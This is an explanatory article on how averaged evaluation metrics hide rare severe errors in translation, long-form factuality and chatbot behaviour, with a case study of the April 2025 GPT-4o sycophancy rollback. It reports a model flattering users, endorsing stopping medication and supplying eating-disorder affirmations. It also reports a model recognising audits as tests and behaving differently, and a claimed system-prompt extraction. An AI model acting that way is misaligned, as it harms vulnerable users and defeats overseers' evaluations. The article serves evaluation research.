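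The team collected MQM annotations for more than 100,000 translated segments (sentences or short passages) from WMT's 2020 competition, in English–German and Chinese–English. The ranking based on these annotations differed substantially from the one based on crowd workers' ratings. The professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine output, which the crowd ratings had not shown, and the two sets of ratings correlated only weakly. Scores from some automatic metrics based on embeddings matched the professionals' ratings better than the crowd workers' ratings did.

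Averaging the scores also hides serious errors. Suppose one system makes 2,000 minor errors in 1,000 segments and no major ones. Another makes 1,500 minor errors and reverses the meaning of 100 segments. Both have an average MQM score of 2.0. A larger weight for major errors would give these two systems different scores, but other combinations of errors would then tie. A developer who needs to know how often a translation is dangerous has to report the number of major errors separately.

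WMT (2026) similarly converts lists of errors into scores out of 100. It subtracts 10 points for a major error and 2.5 for a minor one, so a translation that reverses one instruction scores 90, the same as one with four clumsy phrases.

### Annotators with more time found more errors

MQM scores also depend on how carefully the annotators read. For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), Popov, Negodin and colleagues had 13 professional translators reassess English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition, using a scheme with five severity levels. The translations came from seven machine systems and one human translator.

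WMT's annotators spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment and marked an average of 0.65 errors, while the professionals spent 6.3 minutes and marked 4.66. WMT's annotators marked an average of 0.22 major errors per segment, about an eighth of the professionals' 1.74.

The two groups differed in training, time and annotation scheme, but the scheme probably mattered least. A third group, whose members had to meet stricter language requirements, used essentially the same method as WMT's annotators. They spent about two and a half minutes per segment and marked 3.34 errors.

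The human translation also ranked first when the researchers calculated MQM scores from WMT's annotations, but third when they used the professionals' annotations, behind the translation system Dubformer and Claude 3.5. With the 2020 translations, by contrast, professionals moved human work up. The professionals in the new study still rated the human translation the most fluent of the eight, but two of the machine systems were more accurate, and MQM scores depend mostly on accuracy because most major errors distort the meaning.

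The professionals also gave each segment an overall accuracy score, which had almost no correlation with the number of omissions (−0.02), compared with −0.62 for mistranslations. Omissions were much rarer than mistranslations, at 0.17 per segment against 1.16, but rarity can't fully explain the difference, because passages translated too vaguely were rarer still, at 0.14 per segment, and their correlation was −0.21. The omissions weren't trivial either, with an average severity of 3.58 out of 5. Even an expert's overall score may therefore be a poor guide to whether a word such as "not" is missing.

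### Finding the faulty words automatically

Because professional annotation is slow, WMT also runs a competition for programs that mark translation errors automatically. In 2025, the organizers compared the characters each program marked with those a human annotator had marked. A program earned half credit for a character it correctly marked as part of an error but assigned the wrong severity.

The best main entry was GemSpanEval, a version of Gemma 3 that Google had trained on past MQM annotations. Its F1 averaged 13.5 percent over 16 language pairs and 13.0 percent over 14 of them. For those 14 pairs, the organizers report 47.5 percent for a second human annotator, but the individual results they list average 40.0 percent.

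The human average also combines language pairs with very different results. Agreement was 93 percent in English–Maasai, where annotators often marked an entire segment as wrong, but only 12 percent in English–Japanese and English–Chinese, where errors were small and scattered. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza note in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (2026) that the same person may have annotated some translations twice, which would make agreement look higher than it was.

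Perrella and colleagues mainly studied how to score such programs, and found that some common methods reward failure. One problem is that if every character counts equally, a wrong two-digit dose counts a fiftieth as much as a clumsy clause of 100 characters. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) also notes this effect, and treats locating short, ambiguous spans as less of a concern because they contribute little to the competition score.

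Calculating F1 for each translation and then averaging creates another problem. A translation without errors scores 1 if the program marks nothing. In WMT's 2024 English–Spanish data, 77 percent of the translations had no marked errors, so a program that never reports an error would average 0.77. In the 2025 competition, one program that found under 6 percent of the errors ranked first of 13 by this kind of average, but last when the researchers pooled the errors from all translations before calculating F1.

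They recommend pooling, with each error counted equally regardless of length and partial credit given for partial overlap. WMT adopted this method for its 2026 competition and added weights of 1 for major errors and 0.25 for minor ones. If a translation has one major and four minor errors and a program finds only the major one, the program's recall is now 1 / (1 + 4 × 0.25), or 50 percent, instead of 20 percent.

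A missing "not" needs special treatment, because the translation contains no wrong word to mark. The 2026 competition has a separate field for reporting a minor or major omission without giving its location. WMT also added a task in which programs only have to decide whether a segment is free of errors.

### How far professionals agree

To measure agreement between professionals, Perrella and colleagues used older MQM data in which three people had annotated each translation, and scored one person's marks against another's. F1 ranged from 27.5 to 43.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model Qwen3 235B were close to the human level in Chinese–English and English–Chinese, but people were clearly better in English–German.

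Annotations are less useful for training when annotators disagree. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from the company Cohere, reports that training on human error marks alone barely improved error detection. The team suspected that the annotations were inconsistent and switched to marks made by a strong language model.

More recent models have outperformed professional linguists on one demanding test. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three linguists independently annotate 600 English–Russian translations. They then measured the third linguist and several automatic evaluators against the annotations of the other two. In the best automatic evaluator, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote an error report, and Claude merged the three.

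| | Third linguist | Three models combined | WMT's original annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, all errors | 45.5% | 52.1% | 20.6% |
| Severe errors found | 65.3% | 82.0% | 26.6% |
| Errors called severe that were severe | 65.3% | 70.6% | 62.8% |

The second row counts a severe error as found even if the evaluator called it minor. By that measure, a single linguist did not mark about a third of the severe errors a colleague had marked. Some of these omissions will reflect differences of opinion, but a hospital that relied on one linguist could miss many serious mistakes. The combined models would miss fewer, at an estimated cost of $1,720 per 10,000 segments, compared with $48,920 for one linguist.

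The comparison favors evaluators that mark long spans, because a one-character overlap counted as a match. Perrella and colleagues had shown that this rule can raise the score of an evaluator that marks more text than necessary. *Beyond Prompts* also checked its results with other matching rules.

In other language pairs where professionals had made full MQM annotations, the combined models had a higher F1 than a second annotator, with 39.7 against 35.7 percent in English–German and 49.9 against 42.9 percent in Chinese–English. In English–Italian, only 10.5 percent of the errors the models marked matched a human mark. The human annotations there were made with WMT's quicker method, in which annotators record an error's severity but not its category. Annotators using that method had missed most of the errors in the Russian translations, so some of the apparent false alarms in Italian may be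 real errors that nobody had marked.

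## Long answers with one false claim

Unlike a translation, a chatbot's biography or medical explanation often has no source text to check it against, and one false date may read as smoothly as the true ones around it. Such an error hardly changes a score averaged over the words of the answer, and model graders that give the whole answer a single score often miss it. Checking each claim separately works better, but an average of the results still doesn't show whether the errors are spread across many answers or concentrated in a few.

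### Perplexity as average surprise

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The surprise of a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, in units called nats. A token with a probability of 13.5 percent has a surprise of 2 nats, and one with a probability of about 1 in 22,000 has a surprise of 10. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise:

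perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln P(xᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here n is the number of tokens and P is the probability of token xᵢ given the tokens before it. Lower perplexity is better. Developers mostly calculate perplexity on human-written text to see how well a model predicts that text, but some also use it to judge the fluency of generated text.

Suppose a 500-token answer has an average surprise of 2 nats, which is a perplexity of about 7.4. If one token's surprise rises from 2 nats to 10, the average rises by 8/500, or 0.016 nats, and the perplexity rises to about 7.5.

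A fluent false claim may not raise an answer's perplexity at all. Suppose an answer gives a physicist's birthplace as Vienna when it was Graz. If the model assigns a probability of 60 percent to "Vienna" and 5 percent to "Graz," the surprisals are 0.5 and 3.0 nats, so the false answer has the lower perplexity. Perplexity can be a poor guide even to fluency. Among a few generated texts in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), one that repeated itself and one in very simple language had the lowest perplexity, while a well-formed text that used "carrot" in an unusual context had the highest.

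### The few tokens that matter

On short texts, models with lower perplexity tend to perform better on other tasks, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), but several studies found no such relationship on long texts. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, traced the problem to averaging. One of their test tasks requires a model to find a number in a long list and state it in a full sentence. Most of the sentence repeats the question, so a model can predict nearly all of it without finding the number.

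LongPPL measures perplexity only on tokens that depend on distant text and that a strong model can predict reasonably well when given the full text. To find the tokens that depend on distant text, the method compares each token's probability given everything before it with its probability given only a short stretch, such as the last 64 tokens. In a collection of government reports, the full text made fewer than 10 percent of the tokens more than about 7.4 times as probable. Across nine models, the correlation with scores on a set of long-document tasks was −0.18 for ordinary perplexity and −0.96 for LongPPL, where −1 would be ideal.

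Researchers still use LongPPL, but *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) notes that it can be unstable for documents with fewer than 10 of the tokens it scores. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), it was a worse predictor than ordinary perplexity on short chains of reasoning. LongPPL also measures how well a model predicts the words of an existing document, so it can't reveal a false statement in a new answer.

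*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero et al., 2026) proves that for a common type of language model, some failures must disappear in the average. Its example is a model that copies strings of zeros and ones. If the model copies one kind of string with complete certainty at every length, it copies some other strings wrongly, even though its average surprise on them approaches 0 as they get longer. The experiments used a long row of zeros and the same row with a 1 at the end. If the final 1 has a surprise of 10 nats and the zeros have almost none, the average over 1,000 digits is only about 0.01 nats.

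Looking at fewer tokens doesn't solve every problem, because perplexity also combines accuracy with confidence. For a model that chooses between two options and is always equally confident, Veličković and colleagues write the average surprise as

−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

where a is the share of correct choices and c is the probability the model gives to whichever option it chooses. A model that is right 90 percent of the time with 99 percent confidence has an average surprise of 0.47. Another that is right only 85 percent of the time, with 85 percent confidence, has 0.42. A developer who selected by perplexity would pick the less accurate model.

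### Graders that give one overall score

Developers often ask a language model to grade a whole answer instead. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested such graders by planting errors in long answers, such as changing 1987 to 1887. Depending on its instructions, GPT-4 Turbo gave the same score with and without the error in 54 to 76 percent of the factual cases. A detailed marking guide did not help, since the score stayed the same in 73 percent of these cases with one and in 54 percent when the grader only had to explain its score. Some explanations mentioned the error even though the score had not changed, but reading them recovered only a few of the misses.

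A correct reference answer helped much more. With one, GPT-4 Turbo gave full marks to 11 percent of the answers with factual errors, but it also withheld full marks from 37 percent of answers with harmless changes. Llama 3 70B gave full marks to 1 percent of the answers with factual errors but to only 13 percent of those with harmless changes, so its low miss rate is weak evidence that it can tell factual errors from harmless changes.

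GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, but newer work also finds that graders need evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's accuracy on acceptable outputs and its accuracy on unacceptable ones, so guessing scores 0.5. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims paired with source documents, the best grader without the evidence scored 0.587, and the worst grader with it scored 0.775.

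Graders with access to the sources can also be good at locating an error they have noticed. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), when such graders reported an error, 94.0 to 98.5 percent of the time they cited a passage that the researchers had altered. But graders can correctly flag an answer for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had two small models check answers based on clauses that were no longer in force. The models flagged 62 and 76 percent of these answers, but only 33 and 24 percent when they also had to give the right reason. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because the program that checked the reasons agreed with a person on only 35 of 50 replies.

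In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores fall steadily as errors accumulate. For each of 100 questions, they produced one correct answer and four versions with progressively more errors. The mildest version of an answer about the Fourth of July misdates the adoption of the Declaration of Independence to August 5, 1776, but is otherwise correct. Scores from whole-answer graders had correlations between −0.62 and −0.74 with the level of error, even though the graders were given a reference answer. Scores from methods that split each answer into claims had correlations between −0.82 and −0.87.

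The choice of models could explain some of that gap, but both methods were tested with Llama 3.3 70B. The correlation was −0.74 when it graded whole answers and −0.83 when it only split them into claims, which a small second model then compared with the reference. Splitting itself therefore probably helps, though the experiments date from 2025 and the strongest current graders may do better on whole answers.

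### Checking one claim at a time

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, established the usual procedure for biographies. A language model splits the text into short claims. If a biography says that an architect was born in Lyon in 1931 and studied in Paris, the claims are the birthplace, the year and the place of study. A program then looks for evidence about each claim in Wikipedia, and a model labels the claim as supported or not. The score is

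precision = supported claims / all claims

A later method, SAFE, searches the web for each claim instead, so it can check other topics (*ElementCheck*, 2026). Newer versions mostly try to reduce waste. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, and FaStFact skips the search for claims the model can already judge confidently. Checking can also be cheap when the evidence is already available. Gharsallah and colleagues cite MiniCheck, a small model that matched GPT-4 on LLM-AggreFact at about 1/400 of the cost.

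Claim checkers agree with people fairly well, but still disagree often. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grader with web access that extracts the claims from ChatGPT's answers and identifies minor and major errors. People who independently checked the claims agreed with the grader 75 percent of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that a model judging single facts was 94 percent accurate on long answers in a small test with 50 long questions.

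Splitting an answer into claims rarely introduces a falsehood. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original answer. Another 13 were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text, for example because they used "she" without naming the person.

A bad split can still distort the score. If an answer recommends a drug for adults without kidney disease, and the splitter drops the condition, the checker will reject a claim that the answer never made. *TriQua* (2026) addresses this by keeping qualifiers attached to the fact they modify. Some splitters also produce empty claims, such as "2025 is a date," an example from *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026). An answer with nine true claims and one false one has a precision of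 90 percent, but adding ten true but empty claims would raise it to 95 percent.

Missing evidence usually makes a checker too strict. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders that compared 624 answers with lists of accepted answers were too lenient 5 times and too strict 66 times, mostly because the lists were incomplete. Web searches reduce this problem, but a short search excerpt may still omit the relevant sentence. FaStFact therefore collects longer passages from the documents it finds.

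An answer can also mislead even if every claim in it is true. For example, a biography might say that a banker was convicted of fraud in 2010 but omit that a court overturned the conviction. Precision cannot reveal this omission. RAGAS, one of the methods that Gharsallah and colleagues tested, also calculates recall, the share of claims in a reference answer that the new answer contains. Recall would fall here if the reference mentioned the reversal.

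### The same average from different patterns of error

Suppose a model writes 1,000 biographies of 30 claims each, with one false claim in each biography. Its precision is 29/30, or 96.7 percent. A second model that writes 967 flawless biographies and 33 in which every claim is false also has a precision of 96.7 percent. Every reader of the first model's biographies gets some false information, while most readers of the second model's get none and a few get a biography that is entirely false.

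Reporting the share of answers with at least one false claim separates the two models, at 100 percent and 3.3 percent. A developer should also report how many answers contain one, two or more false claims, since an answer that is wrong throughout may need a different fix from one with a single wrong date. Even a low error rate per claim can affect many readers. If 1 percent of claims are false and the errors are independent, 26 percent of 30-claim answers contain at least one false claim. OpenAI notes in *Introducing GPT-5.2* that error rates are far lower for claims than for answers because most answers contain many claims.

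OpenAI reports both kinds of rate. The results in the table are for prompts representative of real ChatGPT use and come from *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart published with the GPT-5 system card.

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
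| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The first column includes minor errors and the second does not, so comparing them doesn't show how errors are distributed. The answers from gpt-5-thinking averaged about 7.5 claims. If its errors were independent, about 29 percent of answers would contain at least one, yet only 4.8 percent contained a major one. Either most errors were minor or they were concentrated in a few answers. The share of answers with any error would help show which. These rates also depend on the grader's mistakes, which a developer has to correct for.

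A model can improve its precision by saying less, so evaluations also need to count correct claims and, separately, refusals to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini was right 24 percent of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22 percent. But o4-mini was wrong on 75 percent of the questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26 percent because it declined to answer about half of them. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that ranking models by accuracy alone rewards guessing.

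Counting errors also treats a wrong publication date and an invented court ruling as equal. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, had model graders rate the severity of errors by 21 openly available models on a scale up to 4, and described each model with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = A − bm

N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, A is a constant, and a smaller b means severe errors are relatively more common. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both answered 58.6 percent of the questions incorrectly, but their b values were 0.655 and 1.122. According to the formula, each extra point of severity makes DeepSeek's errors about 4.5 times rarer and Ministral's about 13 times rarer.

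When Wang used a coarser severity scale, however, the ranking of models by b changed greatly, and b was almost unrelated to a simpler measure of how many errors were severe. The share of answers with an error above a stated severity is easier to interpret and doesn't depend on a fitted curve.

### Detecting invented names and dates as the model writes

Claim checking happens after the model has finished writing, and one sentence can require dozens of searches. Another approach needs less computation and uses the model's activations, the internal numbers it calculates for each token. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors called probes to use these numbers to recognize invented names, dates, citations and similar items.

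For training, several models wrote long answers full of specific details. Claude Sonnet 4 then marked the items in each answer, searched the web and labeled each one as supported or not. With some short trivia answers added, this gave about 25,000 training examples. The simplest probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations for a token at a late layer of the model, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. An item's score is the highest probability of any token in it. Averaging would weaken the signal, because in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

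A second version also trains LoRA adapters, small additions to the model's layers. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B on long answers, using the AUC from the section on brain scans. Here the AUC is the probability that an invented item gets a higher score than a real one.

| Detector | AUC | Invented items found when 10% of real items are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% |
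| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 72% |

Perplexity did poorly in this test because the model often assigned high probability to its own fabricated claims. Dilution over the whole answer does not explain the result, since the test computed perplexity for each item separately.

The probes did about as well on medical questions they had not seen in training, and a probe trained on one model usually worked almost as well on another's text. But they all did better on text from smaller models than from larger ones, so they may be less accurate on today's strongest systems. The adapters can also change what the model writes. Adding a penalty for such changes kept the outputs of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B nearly the same, and the probe had an AUC of 0.89.

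Errors in the labels limit both the training and the testing of the probes. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labeling procedure found 80.6 percent of them and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged items. Some of the probes' apparent false alarms may therefore be fabrications that the labeling missed.

Suppose an answer contains 50 names and dates, one of them invented. At the setting in the table, the better probe has a 72 percent chance of flagging the invented one, but it also flags about five real ones. About one flag in eight would therefore be correct. The flags could still help a fact-checker decide where to look first, but they are too unreliable to use for deleting names and dates automatically.

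The probes also have trouble with claims that connect real things wrongly. The claim that Rosalind Franklin shared the 1962 Nobel Prize in medicine is false, but the person, the year and the prize are all real.

Obeso and colleagues also had the model stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Without this rule, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80 percent of the SimpleQA questions and got fewer than 30 percent of those right. Stricter thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but thresholds strict enough to meaningfully reduce false answers also removed about half of the correct ones.

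## The ChatGPT update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

Claim checkers can detect a false date, but an answer can also do harm by agreeing with the user too readily. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, behavior known as sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. The update had done well in automated tests and a user trial, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and the users' approval partly rewarded it.

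### From release to withdrawal

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

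Some of the replies were dangerous. When a user wrote that he was going to stop taking his medication, ChatGPT said it was proud of him, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) reported. When another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg.

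### Four kinds of review

OpenAI had reviewed the update in four ways before releasing it.

| Review | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behavior |
| Expert spot checks | Extended conversations between the model and experienced model designers | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off |
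| Safety evaluations | Mostly requests from malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide | Did not block the release |
| A/B test | Feedback and usage from a small number of ChatGPT users | Favorable |

OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not track sycophancy, although its published guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

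The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the testers did not explicitly flag it during hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, but released it because the users in the trial had liked it.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called this the biggest miss. Lambert (2025) is more sympathetic in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. He estimates that a review like this produces hundreds of signals, so many that developers can easily forget they may not be measuring something important.

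### How user approval entered the training

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with a weighted set of reward signals, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

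A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. With the main reward alone, training favors the candid answer. If the thumbs signal makes up 40 percent of a weighted average, the candid answer gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 and the flattering one gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72, so training favors the flattering answer. The same happens whenever the thumbs signal's weight is above one third. OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

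Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Someone who has just described a business plan may not fairly judge a reply that criticizes it.

The update also changed ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and used more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem.

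### Why the A/B test was favorable

In an A/B test, some users get the new model while others keep the old one, and the developer compares the averages for the two groups. OpenAI used aggregate metrics based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. It had just trained the model to get more thumbs-up and fewer thumbs-down clicks.

Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 4 percent of candid answers and 6 percent of flattering ones. If the share of flattering answers rises from 10 to 40 percent, the overall thumbs-up rate rises from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. The A/B test then shows an improvement caused entirely by the increase in flattery. A larger test would measure the 4.8 percent more precisely but wouldn't correct the bias. SSIM had the same double role in the fastMRI competition.

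Clicks also record a user's immediate reaction. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user might give a thumbs-up to a reply that praises a plan to quit work, then regret quitting a month later, after the test has ended.

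### A missing measurement

When one translation in a thousand loses its "not," the average score falls too little to notice. Averaging did not hide the April failure in this way. Sycophancy can affect the whole approach of an answer, so the failure was not localized. It was probably not rare either, since OpenAI describes a general shift in the model's personality, and some testers noticed that something was off without looking for sycophancy.

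The speed of the complaints is weaker evidence that the failure was common, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If each had one conversation a week and one in 10,000 conversations went wrong, there would be 50,000 bad conversations a week. OpenAI did not publish how often the withdrawn model was sycophantic. Replies as extreme as the one about medication may have been rare even if milder flattery was common.

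Judging answers one by one would not have been enough to detect the problem, because a thumbs-up already rates a single answer, and the person giving it is the one the model has flattered. OpenAI needed to check each answer for flattery, such as praising a user's plan more than it deserved. Even a simple average of the results might then have revealed the change, because flattery seems to have affected so many answers.

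### Testers can raise false alarms

The testers' doubts were justified this time, but a developer who withheld every update that felt wrong would also block good ones. Lambert notes that models often seem odd and that it can be very hard to work out why. In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica thinks experts may detect subtle changes better than benchmarks do. But she doubts that their judgments of a model's personality are stable or show how risky an update is.

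Testers' false alarms could easily outnumber their correct ones. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioral problem, and testers have doubts about all of these and about 30 percent of the rest. Out of 100 updates, they would have doubts about 10 bad ones and 27 good ones, so almost three quarters of their alarms would be false. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year but did not report how often testers had doubts about the others.

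A developer can respond to such doubts without canceling the release, for example by delaying it to write a targeted test. OpenAI could have given the old and new models a few hundred prompts in which users propose bad plans, then compared how often each model endorsed the plans.

Users' impressions can also mislead. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes complaints that ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever. The journalist's five tests suggested otherwise, though five are too few to be conclusive.

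### Other evidence about the cause

Most of the evidence about the April update comes from OpenAI, which explained its decisions only after the release had gone wrong. The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt, which included an instruction to match the user's tone and "vibe."

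In its longer account, OpenAI mentions the system prompt only as part of the fix. The company changed the prompt on Sunday and began replacing the model on Monday, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the prompt and how much from the model. The problem may also have started before this update. In a post quoted by Fortune, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic.

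Investigators may eventually learn more. Forty-two state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on June 12, 2026, and their demands included records on sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

### What OpenAI promised and later published

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even subtle updates.

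The GPT-5 system card, published that August, gives sycophancy scores for OpenAI's models on fixed conversations that resembled real ones and could elicit a bad response. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better.

OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests of gpt-5-main, using a random sample of its answers. The model was sycophantic 69 percent less often than the latest GPT-4o with free users and 75 percent less often with paying users. This addressed the main weakness of the April test by counting a specific behavior instead of relying on users' approval.

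The figures are relative, however, so a fall of 69 percent could mean a drop from 10 percent of answers to 3.1 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.31 percent. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scoring method recognized. If OpenAI used a similar method to label the answers in the A/B tests, those results would miss the other kinds too.

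In October 2025, OpenAI introduced new evaluation sets for related risks after working with more than 170 mental health experts. For GPT-5.1, it reported both offline tests and measurements from real use, including for emotional reliance. OpenAI explained that the offline tests came closer to a worst case because they typically used very long conversations that already contained bad replies from earlier models.

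OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of emotional reliance for users under 18. Astra did better than its predecessor, but OpenAI warns that because the test uses difficult cases, the results do not show how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it internally, because of Astra's ability to hack and act autonomously, not because of sycophancy.

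### Anthropic's tests in 2026

Anthropic, which develops Claude, published absolute rates of sycophancy in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). It used an automatic grader to check about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. The rate was 9 percent overall, but 25 percent in conversations about relationships and 38 percent in those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12 percent of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

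The researchers then built a harder test from conversations that users had shared through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. They selected cases where earlier Claude models had been sycophantic and had newer models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. A separate Claude model graded the answers, so a user's approval did not count in a model's favor. The grader may have mislabeled some conversations, since the researchers checked only a small subset by hand.

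A model can also become too negative. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A developer who tracked only sycophancy would have seen only the improvement.

Anthropic also audits new models with an investigator model that probes them in simulated scenarios and a judge model that scores their behavior. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes running 2,300 sessions per model and scoring about 30 aspects of behavior. This broad coverage makes it less likely that a harmful tendency will go unmeasured, but models can sometimes recognize the audit as a test.

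Anthropic found evidence in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior. If a model flatters people less when it recognizes a test, the audit will underestimate how sycophantic the model is with real users.

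## Code failures too rare to appear in 2,000 runs

OpenAI missed sycophancy in April 2025 because no launch test measured it. A developer who tests for a failure can still miss it by running the test too few times. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) give an example in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They asked Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, to complete a line of Python that compares two secret codes. An ordinary comparison can stop at the first character that differs, so an attacker who measures its running time may learn something about the secret. The researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further on selected examples) to use a Python function that avoids this. The fine-tuned model still occasionally writes the ordinary comparison, but 2,000 runs typically contain no such failure.

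Developers can estimate the rate of such a failure without waiting for it to appear. They can extrapolate from the riskiest prompts, sample from a version of the model that fails more often, or work through progressively more severe cases. These methods need far fewer runs than direct counting, but their estimates can be badly wrong if the rare failures differ in kind from the cases used to make them.

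### What zero failures can show

If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the answer is

upper limit ≈ 3/n

If a test finds no failures in n runs, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 2,000 runs, the limit is 0.15 percent, or one failure in 667 runs. Reichherzer and colleagues typically saw no failures in 2,000 runs before or after the fine-tuning. In those cases, both versions of the model have the same upper limit, so the test doesn't show whether the fine-tuning helped.

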